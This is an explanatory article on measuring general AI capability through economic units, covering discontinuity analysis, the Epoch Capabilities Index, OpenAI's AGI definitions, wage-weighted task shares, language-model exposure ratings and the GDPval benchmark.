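# Economic value and labor replacement as measures of general AI capability

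## Why general AI has no obvious unit of measurement

Economic measures of AI use units that economists already apply to people and firms: the share of paid work a system can do, the human labor it can replace, the revenue it earns, and the growth it adds to a country's output. Researchers and companies turned to these units because modern AI systems do many kinds of work, and no single physical quantity measures all of it. Engineers can compare two explosives by the energy each releases per kilogram, but there is no equivalent unit for a program that drafts contracts, debugs software and translates letters.

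A unit of measurement for general AI would help distinguish steady progress from a sudden leap. Forecasters have long disagreed about which of the two will bring AI to human-level ability. The answer affects policy because a leap would probably come sooner than people predicted, shift power more sharply and leave less time to prepare. Deciding whether a leap has happened requires specifying what increased and by how much.

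### Counting a jump in years

A *discontinuity* is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate on the same measure. The best-developed procedure for finding one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues searched the history of technology for discontinuities to learn how common they are.

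The researchers first choose a measure and collect its values over time, for instance the pounds of cotton one person can clean of seeds in a day. They decide what trend the earlier points followed, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and work out its yearly rate. For each new point they calculate how long the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain, then subtract the time that really passed:

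discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Patchy data can produce a large discontinuity by chance, so a researcher also judges whether the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. If it does, the discontinuity counts as "robust".

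Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. There were 88 jumps in all, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the group deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

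The arithmetic is simple but requires judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the past rate as the average between the last point and an earlier point that the researcher selects, rather than the slope of a line of best fit. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which steepens toward a vertical line, and on that curve the ship was 11 to 13 years early.

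A jump in progress can disappear when the measure changes. The 1858 telegraph cable needed 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, which beat a steamship by more than a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. The cable was therefore one of the largest jumps on record in the speed of short messages, but may have been no progress for long ones. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists eight possible measures, including output under laboratory conditions, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injured workers.

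### A system with no single purpose

Disagreements over how to measure a cable or a bridge stay manageable because everyone knows roughly what it is for. The same holds for AI that does one job. Chess programs have Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, and between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, puts a visible jump in 2007 at a bit over five years. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labeling contest in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years.

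A general system is hard to measure because it can improve at different rates on different tasks. Suppose a new model solves twice as many olympiad mathematics problems as its predecessor, writes slightly better code and translates no better than before. Measuring its overall improvement requires deciding how much weight to give each task, and nothing in the technology determines those weights.

Another difficulty is that the years-of-progress test divides a gain by a rate, which makes sense only if a unit means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, test scores do not work this way. A person who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than a person who scores four. Ratings such as Elo do have regular steps, since each step raises the odds of winning by the same factor.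 But if two equal steps take a person's chance of outscoring someone from 50% to 73% to 88%, their mathematical ability has not necessarily gone up by two equal amounts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has built a single scale without any economics in it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI describes it, combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In outline:

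expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the slope, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model gets a high ECI by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

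The years-of-progress test can be applied to the ECI. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models without that training. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and the previous best, three months earlier, was 130. The index had gained about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and that previous best, so by AI Impacts' method o1-mini was about two years early. With Epoch's figure of 6 points a year, it was a little under one year early. Both results are far below the ten-year threshold. At 14 points a year, a moderate discontinuity would now require a jump of more than 140 points, about four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable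 5. AI Impacts chose its thresholds with centuries of ships and towers in mind, and almost no advance would meet them in a field moving this fast. The change of pace, from 6 points a year to 14, is easier to see in the ECI record than any single jump. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting such accelerations as one of its uses.

A point of ECI is hard to interpret. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores for readers. The essay on the missing y-axis likens the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on the statistician's assumptions, and notes that the trait behind ECI is a tendency to score well on benchmarks. One dimension also may not be enough. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which is a problem for any scale that ranks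 all tests by a single difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each model four separate abilities.

### The economic proposal

Economists use prices to add up unlike things when they total a country's output. A haircut and a ton of steel share no physical unit, but both have a price. The economic proposal for measuring AI similarly weights each thing a system can do by what the work is worth.

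The best-known economic definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in the Charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights each skill by the economic value of the work that needs it. It also takes human performance as the baseline and, by requiring autonomy, excludes tools that only help people work faster.

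The definition leaves some terms open. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the results would differ. The value of work could mean its price today or its price after AI has made it cheap, in which case a task would count for less as AI got better at it. The definition also sets a threshold without measuring progress toward it. A system that beats people at a tenth of valuable work and one that beats them at two-fifths both fall short, and expressing the gap between them requires measuring the share of work at which each system beats people.

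OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, led to a definition of AGI based on profit. The contract ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a more concrete test than the Charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through its versions. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that under a 2023 agreement AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

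Accounts differ on how the clause's profit test related to its other terms. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, describes it as a category, "sufficient AGI", that OpenAI could declare separately. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so both accounts rely on leaks.

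The $100 billion figure is an odd measure of capability on either reading. It came from a limit on what early investors could collect, so a company with a different financing deal would have had a different threshold for AGI. It also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which someone would have had to judge before the profits arrived.

Later agreements changed the test and then dropped it. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a license through 2032. The term AGI does not appear in that announcement. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory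 firm that follows the company, both interpret the new terms as ending the clause. In the same month OpenAI published new principles that emphasize AGI less than the Charter does, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

### From capability to output

The Charter concerns what AI can do, while the profit test concerns what customers will pay for it. These are two steps in a sequence of four: what AI can do, what people use it for, what users pay, and what the economy produces as a result.

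A *task* is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract, and an *occupation* is the set of tasks that goes with a job title, such as lawyer. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 19,000 tasks. The *wage bill* of a task is the total pay for it, calculated as the number of workers times their hourly wage times the hours each spends on it. If 1,000 paralegals earn $30 an hour and each spends 500 hours a year summarizing documents, that task has a wage bill of $15 million a year. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year.

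The share of paid tasks that AI could perform, weighted by their wage bills, measures the first link in the chain from AI capability to economic growth. Graded tests such as GDPval, in which experts compare AI's work with a professional's, also measure this link. The share of tasks for which people use AI measures the next one, since a bank may have a system that can review loan files and still pay clerks to review them. Labor replacement involves both links, because AI has to do the work at acceptable quality and lower cost, and then an employer has to switch to it. Revenue measures what users pay. GDP growth is the last link, and definitions of "transformative" AI by the growth it causes also belong there.

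Factors other than capability affect every link between what AI can do and its measured economic value. Habit and law affect use, competition affects price, and GDP moves with harvests, wars and interest rates. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports, from the company's own usage data, that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power for the model's thinking as the typical user. OpenAI sells that computing power and has an interest in people using more of it, and heavier use does not prove better results. Still, a sevenfold difference among customers of one product shows that use can vary widely with no change in what AI can do.

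Any unit on the chain should track general capability. It should rise when systems improve across the board, and stay the same when a company only cuts its prices or office workers get used to a product. ECI is a useful comparison because it contains no wages or prices. When ECI and an economic unit give different results, either could be wrong, but the difference is a reason to look for a cause.

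The unit should also register a sudden advance, close to when it happens and roughly in proportion to its size. The historical record gives some reason to doubt that measures of economic value do this. AI Impacts sorted its measures into features of a product, such as the size of a ship; proxies for performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker; and proxies for overall value, such as the real price of books. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The three value measures had none. Grace cautions that three is a small number and that these were especially hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed some jumps. Revenue and GDP are value measures, while the share of tasks that AI can do is closer to performance.

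## The share of paid tasks that AI can do

OpenAI's Charter sets its threshold for AGI at "most economically valuable work". One way to measure progress toward such a threshold is to list the tasks that people do for pay, mark the ones AI can do, and add up the pay that goes with them. The result is the *task share*:

task share = (sum of the wage-bill weights of the tasks AI can do) / (sum of the wage-bill weights of all tasks)

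A task's *wage-bill weight* is its wage bill, the total pay for it.

Suppose an economy has only three tasks. Bookkeeping accounts for 50% of all pay, translation for 30% and customer support for 20%. One model can do only bookkeeping, and another can do only translation and customer support. Both have a task share of 50%. If tasks were counted equally, the first model would have a share of 33% and the second 67%.

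The weighted figure measures how much pay goes with the work a model can do. It doesn't show that these two models have no skill in common, or that one of them covers more kinds of work. The plain count does reflect breadth, but it depends on how finely the list divides the work. If statisticians split bookkeeping into invoicing, payroll and ledgers, the bookkeeping model would do three tasks out of five, and its count would rise from 33% to 60% with no change in the model. Its weighted share would stay at 50%, because the three new tasks together would have the same weight as the old one.

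### Could do, could do profitably, does do

The formula leaves open what "can do" means. A model might process an insurance claim correctly in a test where someone has laid out every document for it. At a real insurer, engineers would first have to connect the model to customer records and find a way to catch its mistakes, and the company would pay for that only if it expected to save money. Even then, it might keep using clerks for a while. One model can therefore have three different shares: the share of paid tasks it could do in principle, the share it could do profitably within about a year, and the share it does now.

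The share of paid tasks that AI could do profitably depends on local wages, records and infrastructure as well as on the technology. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the labor in each of 18,797 tasks, given the conditions in each of 124 countries. The share of tasks for which it judged this feasible ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgments were negative but would have been positive under US conditions.

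The atlas covers all automation, including robots and simple rule-based software, and its entries are a model's judgments. In 11 of 12 countries, though, its country-specific scores were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. If these judgments are roughly right, a country could raise its profitable share by digitizing its records, without any advance in AI.

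### Davidson's 20% and 100%

The best-known use of task share in forecasting relies on the middle definition, work that AI could do profitably within a year. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is about how quickly AI might go from being very useful economically to matching people at nearly all mental work, a period forecasters call *takeoff*. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them.

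Each term has a definition. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, a *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. For a plumber it includes looking at the problem and deciding what to do, but excludes the physical labor. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of task T = (total pay people earn while doing T) / (total pay people earn)

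AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations could profitably do the necessary engineering and reorganization, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI can "automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone now doing it. A system able to do half of all mental work could perform 50% of those tasks, but could automate far fewer if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

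Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, such as the years between 5% and 30% annual growth. He preferred task share because physical bottlenecks could keep GDP from rising long after AI became very capable. He calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". With a 5% starting point, a one-off success such as automated driving could be enough to trigger it, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He reckons that AI able to do 20% of tasks, deployed wherever it was profitable, could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since people earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion GDP. Equal increases in task share need not add equal amounts of output. At 100%, AI systems could together replace all human mental work.

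Davidson's forecast depends on how much more *effective compute* is needed and how fast it grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess is that training an AI for 100% of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20%, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by about a factor of three each year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. His best guess falls to five years when the model includes AI speeding up AI research. When he ran the model many times with varying inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

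A rise from 20% to 100% in 2.9 years would average about 28 percentage points a year. The rise could still be smooth, since Davidson's model assumes that capability improves continuously with effective compute. It might contain no discontinuity by the years-of-progress test, even though AI would go from useful software to a replacement for all mental work in under three years.

Davidson concedes that there is not yet a straightforward way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. He estimated the share at the time of writing from the size of the AI market. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, and published estimates put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that the share was less than 1%. This method underestimates the share if firms are slow to buy systems that would pay for themselves.

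### Rating tasks one by one

A more direct estimate requires judging each task on the list. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this. Its authors, most of them at OpenAI, took the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish each one in half the time or less without any loss of quality. They labeled a task E1 if the model alone would be enough, E2 if someone would have to build further software around the model, and E0 otherwise. The tasks labeled E1 or E2 are "exposed" to AI.

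About 15% of tasks were E1. Adding E2 tasks raised the share to 47% when human raters classified the tasks and 56% when GPT-4 did. The paper's main score counts an E2 task as half an E1 task, as a rough allowance for the extra investment it needs. By that score, about 19% of workers had jobs in which at least half the tasks were exposed.

Exposure is broader than the share of tasks that AI can do, because it includes tasks that AI only speeds up. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time with ChatGPT is still drafting contracts, and "GPTs are GPTs" notes that exposure does not distinguish helping workers from replacing them. The 15% and 47–56% figures are also shares of tasks rather than of pay. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, so weighting by wages would probably have raised both figures.

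The ratings involved a good deal of guesswork. The human raters knew language models well but did not work in most of the occupations they rated. They mostly judged general activities without seeing which jobs included them, and one activity could cover very different work. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applied both to online merchants, who work on a computer, and to casino cashiers, who work across a counter. Barbers scored fairly high on exposure because the scores did not fully reflect how much each task matters to the job.

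Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. Each marked about 15% of tasks as E1, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, mostly on tasks that neither marked. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. Agreement was better on the broader question of whether a task was exposed at all, with a correlation of 0.65.

Many other researchers have reused these scores, usually without redoing the ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores describe what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023, and that this qualification is often left out. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of working conditions, still uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models. Ratings from 2023 don't reflect any later advances in AI.

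*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tracked progress by testing successive models on more than 6,000 text-based O*NET tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was broad and continuous, with little sign of "crashing waves", meaning abrupt jumps confined to narrow sets of tasks.

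This is the most direct evidence so far that task-level capability has risen without sudden jumps, though it covers only text tasks selected in advance as suitable for language models, so it would miss a sudden gain in other abilities. The measure also can't show a jump equal to ten years of progress. At the observed rate of 10 points in five quarters, or 8 points a year, such a jump would be 80 points, but a share that starts at 60% can rise by at most 40.

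### Putting a wage value on the ratings

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) come closer to the wage-bill formula in *The Iceberg Index*. They represent the US workforce as 151 million simulated workers in 923 occupations, and use the same list of skills to describe these workers and more than 13,000 AI tools. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to do the relevant work. For each occupation, they weight the skills by importance, automatability and prevalence, then use wages and employment to express the result as a share of all pay.

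In computing and technology jobs, where people already use AI heavily, the overlap between AI tools and human skills comes to 2.2% of US wage value, or about $211 billion. Applying the same method to administrative, financial and professional work gives 11.7%. The reported dollar value is about $1.2 trillion, although 11.7% of the $9.4 trillion reported for the whole labor market is nearer $1.1 trillion.

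Chopra and colleagues' 11.7% is far below Eloundou and colleagues' 47–56%, even though it came two years later and AI had improved in between. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether software could someday halve the time a task takes, while Chopra and colleagues asked whether tools for the skill exist now. Chopra and colleagues also checked their method against real use. They sorted the states into three groups by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and into three groups by the index. The groups matched for 69% of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. But they ran that check on the 2.2% figure for technology jobs, so it lends little support to the 11.7%.

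The index also measures the availability of tools, not how well they work. Many new products built on an old model would raise it, but a much better model might not until developers built products with it. The index is meant to map technical exposure, not to predict job losses or the speed of adoption.

### Scoring capability, use and execution separately

Several recent indexes mix what AI can do with what people use it for. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, including Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" index, which draws on both Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and records of Claude use at work. A mixed index may be good at forecasting which jobs will change, but when it rises, a reader cannot tell whether AI improved or more people started using it.

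In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Li Gan (2026) had a language model score the 19,265 O*NET tasks for capability, meaning whether a leading model with ordinary tools could do the task to a professional standard, regardless of whether that would be legal or profitable. On average, AI was capable of 36% of an occupation's tasks, and of 49% in white-collar occupations. Across white-collar occupations, capability had a correlation of 0.48 with actual use of Claude, so use would be a poor stand-in for capability.

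Gan's other score separates *execution*, or producing a first version of something, from *evaluation*, or judging whether it is right. Programmers mostly execute, while underwriters and financial examiners mostly evaluate, although AI's capability is high in all of these jobs. The distinction affects how much human labor AI would replace if it could do a given share of tasks. Gan assumes, without testing it, that some evaluation always stays with people because somebody has to certify the work and accept responsibility for it. He compared the execution scores with ratings from four people, who each rated 200 tasks. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's ratings, but pairs of raters differed by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale.

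Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks to measure use. To measure capability, they built almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and gave them to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model. Kimi usually followed the right sequence of steps, scoring 4.1 out of 5 on average, but got only about 60% of the individual software commands right. Use was lower than capability, and the conversations covered at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations.

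The study's evidence on capability is weaker than it looks, because Kimi wrote the scenarios, attempted them, and simulated the software it was supposed to operate, while a language model graded the results. Scenarios that a model invents may leave out the awkward parts of real work. The conversations came from people with free access to various versions of ChatGPT, including old ones, so they may understate current use. Graded tests such as GDPval, which covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, instead use tasks from real professionals.

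### When a language model does the rating

Rating 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so most recent work has a language model do it. The results depend heavily on which model is used. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three companies rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, with the same instructions. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above one half was below 0.1% using one model's ratings and 38% using another's.

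The models agreed much better on how jobs rank by exposure, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings, so Henseke and colleagues used only ranks in their own analysis. Ranks are enough for an economist asking whether more exposed jobs lost more pay, but they can't be used to estimate task share. A ranking can show that accountants are more exposed than nurses, but not whether AI can do 10% of paid work or 40%.

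*What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) reports smaller differences between the scores of three 2026 models. Each model gave a zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks, since the instructions excluded work that was physically out of reach. On the remaining tasks, one model's average score was 59.6 and the other two averaged about 52. Clear rules about what to exclude seem to bring models' scores closer together, with the remaining differences in how exposed they rate the rest of the work.

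Replacing the model that rates tasks with a newer one makes it harder to measure progress. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors did. Scores for the same jobs had a correlation of 0.54 between an older and a newer Llama model, 0.36 between Amazon's Nova models, and 0.68 between two current models from different companies. If researchers re-rate the task list each year with the latest model, part of any increase may come from the change of rater rather than an advance in capability.

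Averaging ratings from several models reduces the scatter. Henseke and colleagues raised the reliability of their rankings from 0.75 with one rater to 0.96 with the whole panel. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and models trained on similar text may well share some. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes that raters work from evidence, such as news reports of real AI deployments and published tests of what AI can do, and that researchers make the ratings open to inspection and revalidate them regularly. Readers could then at least check the evidence when a rating changes.

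Human choices also affect the measured level of exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) computes average exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of US workers under five versions of the score, with results ranging from 0.09 to 0.26. Its own index falls above or below the benchmark depending on the weight given to E2 tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half.

### Which year's wages?

The share of paid tasks that AI can do depends on which year's pay is used to weight the tasks. Most working Americans farmed in 1800, and very few do today. Suppose, for illustration, that farming accounted for 75% of the value of US work in 1800 and accounts for 1% now. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines can do nearly everything an 1800 farmhand did, so they have automated about three-quarters of American work by 1800 weights but at most 1% by current weights. A task share can therefore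 be high even when the machines are nowhere near general intelligence.

Current weights can also make a model's task share fall because employers have adopted it. Suppose that in the three-task economy, the bookkeeping model takes over all the bookkeeping, and the former bookkeepers become translators and support staff. Nobody earns a wage for bookkeeping any more, so its weight falls to zero. Translation might now take 60% of pay and support 40%. The model can do neither, so its task share drops from 50% to 0%.

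A share with current weights therefore counts only the work that AI could do and people still do. It falls whenever employers hand some of that work over to AI. It could reach 100% only if AI became able to do all the work people were still paid for before employers replaced them. If displaced workers kept moving to jobs that AI could not do, the share would stay below 100% however capable AI became.

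The share can also change even if the technology stays the same. Average exposure in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24 on Henseke and colleagues' index, which applied the same ratings to both periods. Almost all of the rise came from people changing occupations.

Fixing the weights in one year, as Davidson does with 2020, solves these problems. Bookkeeping keeps its 50% after the bookkeepers have gone, and the share can reach 100%. The drawback is that new kinds of work have no weight. A list of tasks from 1800 would include nothing involving software, X-rays or aircraft, so a machine could do everything on it without being able to write code. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. If many people in 2035 earned their living by checking the work of AI systems, an AI able to do 100% of 2020's tasks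 might still be unable to do theirs.

The choice of weights probably matters little over a few years. Gan scored O*NET's task lists from November 2021 and May 2026, and the two sets of occupation-level capability scores had a correlation of 0.998. O*NET may be slow to add new work, but there is no sign that the mix of tasks within jobs changed quickly in that period. Weights from 2020 should work well enough for a three-year takeoff, but they would be badly out of date by the end of a thirty-year one.

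### Do wages measure ability?

Measuring general capability by task share assumes that a dollar of pay represents about the same amount of ability in every job. This is partly true for people. O*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much preparation they need, and Eloundou and colleagues found that median pay rose with each step, from $30,230 in the group needing about three months to $80,980 in the group needing four years or more.

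For AI, though, pay does not seem to track how hard the work is. In the group needing the least preparation, no workers had jobs with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% in the fourth group and 26.5% in the highest. Much low-paid work involves moving about and handling objects, which most people learn in childhood and language models cannot do. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, which removes the physical part of such work, but he still weights each task by the hourly wage of whoever does it, so an hour a surgeon spends filling in forms is weighted at a surgeon's wage.

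Scarcity also raises pay. Two translators may be equally skilled, but the one whose language fewer people know can charge more. A model that learned both languages equally well would gain more task share from the rarer one. If more people learned that language and translators' rates fell, the model's share would fall too.

Licensing limits the supply of workers. If a state halved the number of licenses for an occupation, the remaining license holders could charge more, and the weight of their tasks might rise although the tasks had not become any harder. Licenses can also stop AI from doing work it can do. Gan deliberately leaves such rules out of the capability score. A task that the law reserves for people would presumably not meet Davidson's "readily" criterion, so a change in the law could immediately raise the share.

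Dangerous work often pays extra for the risk. Part of a commercial diver's wage compensates for the chance of dying, which is unrelated to how hard the dive is to plan. Software that planned dives would not face that risk, but the planning would still be valued at a diver's hourly wage.

Unpaid work has no weight in this measure. Teaching a child to read adds to the wage bill if a tutor does it, but not if a parent does. The US pay data that Eloundou and colleagues used mostly leave out self-employed, undocumented and informal workers, so some paid work is missing too. The measure would have missed far more work in 1800, when enslaved people and family members did much of the farm work without wages.

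Wage weights can be defended because pay reflects what it would be worth to automate a task. If AI improves at everything, its share of paid tasks will rise under almost any weights, and errors in different directions may partly cancel out. The weights matter more when AI improves unevenly. A small improvement that made AI just good enough for one large, well-paid occupation could add several percentage points to the share, while a household robot that learned to cook, clean and care for the elderly would add only the weight of the people paid to do these things.

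## Expert-graded tests of occupational work

Raters who score O*NET tasks for exposure judge a written description of the work without seeing AI attempt it. A more direct test is to give a model the assignment a professional would get and ask experts in the field whether the result is as good as a colleague's. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues had workers grade models' answers to text tasks. The best-known such test is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) present the test as a way to measure economically relevant ability directly, since data on adoption and growth lag the technology.

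### How OpenAI chose the work

OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including finance, manufacturing, health care and government. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, then kept the occupations that are mostly digital. GPT-4o labeled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. The researchers then chose the five remaining occupations in each sector with the largest total pay.

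Retail yielded only four occupations, so the list has 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a third of the $9.4 trillion that Chopra and colleagues reported for the whole US labor market. The assignment rule produced some odd placements in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which lists private detectives under retail and concierges under real estate. Registered nursing also qualified as digital, though much of it involves handling patients. GDPval covers only the parts of a nurse's job that can be done on a computer, such as assessing photographs of skin lesions.

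Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the *deliverable*, the document, spreadsheet or other file that the professional produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote in Excel that complies with World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

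The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's reported scores are based on these. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, but a few very long ones raise the average. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. The public tasks draw on 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for these occupations, or 14%.

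### Grading against a professional

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every public task and had three people grade each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

The main score is the *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Because ties count, equal quality corresponds to a rate above 50%. For example, if graders compared the work of two equally good accountants and called 14% of the comparisons ties, each accountant would win 43% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

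Some graders may have guessed which deliverables came from AI, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Recognizing AI work could have raised or lowered its scores, depending on what the grader thought of AI.

### From 48% to 74%

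Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025 with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Graders liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* that the rate was 13.7% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and just over 40% for the strongest setting of GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

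A model's GDPval score depends partly on how carefully someone has set it up. Many of GPT-5's losses came from obvious formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. It then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points with no change to the model.

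*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of comparisons with professionals' work, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. These are OpenAI's official scores and come from human experts, though the company has not said how many people graded each deliverable in the later rounds.

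This rise was faster than the 2025 linear trend predicted. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the rate rose about 27 points in 15 months, or 21 points a year. At that pace, the next 34 points would have taken about 19 months, but OpenAI's models gained them in at most six or seven months. By the years-of-progress test, GPT-5.2 Pro was about one year early. The comparison with GPT-5 somewhat overstates the progress, because a Pro model uses more computing power per answer than a standard model. The five points gained from better prompting also show how much of such a rise could come from setup.

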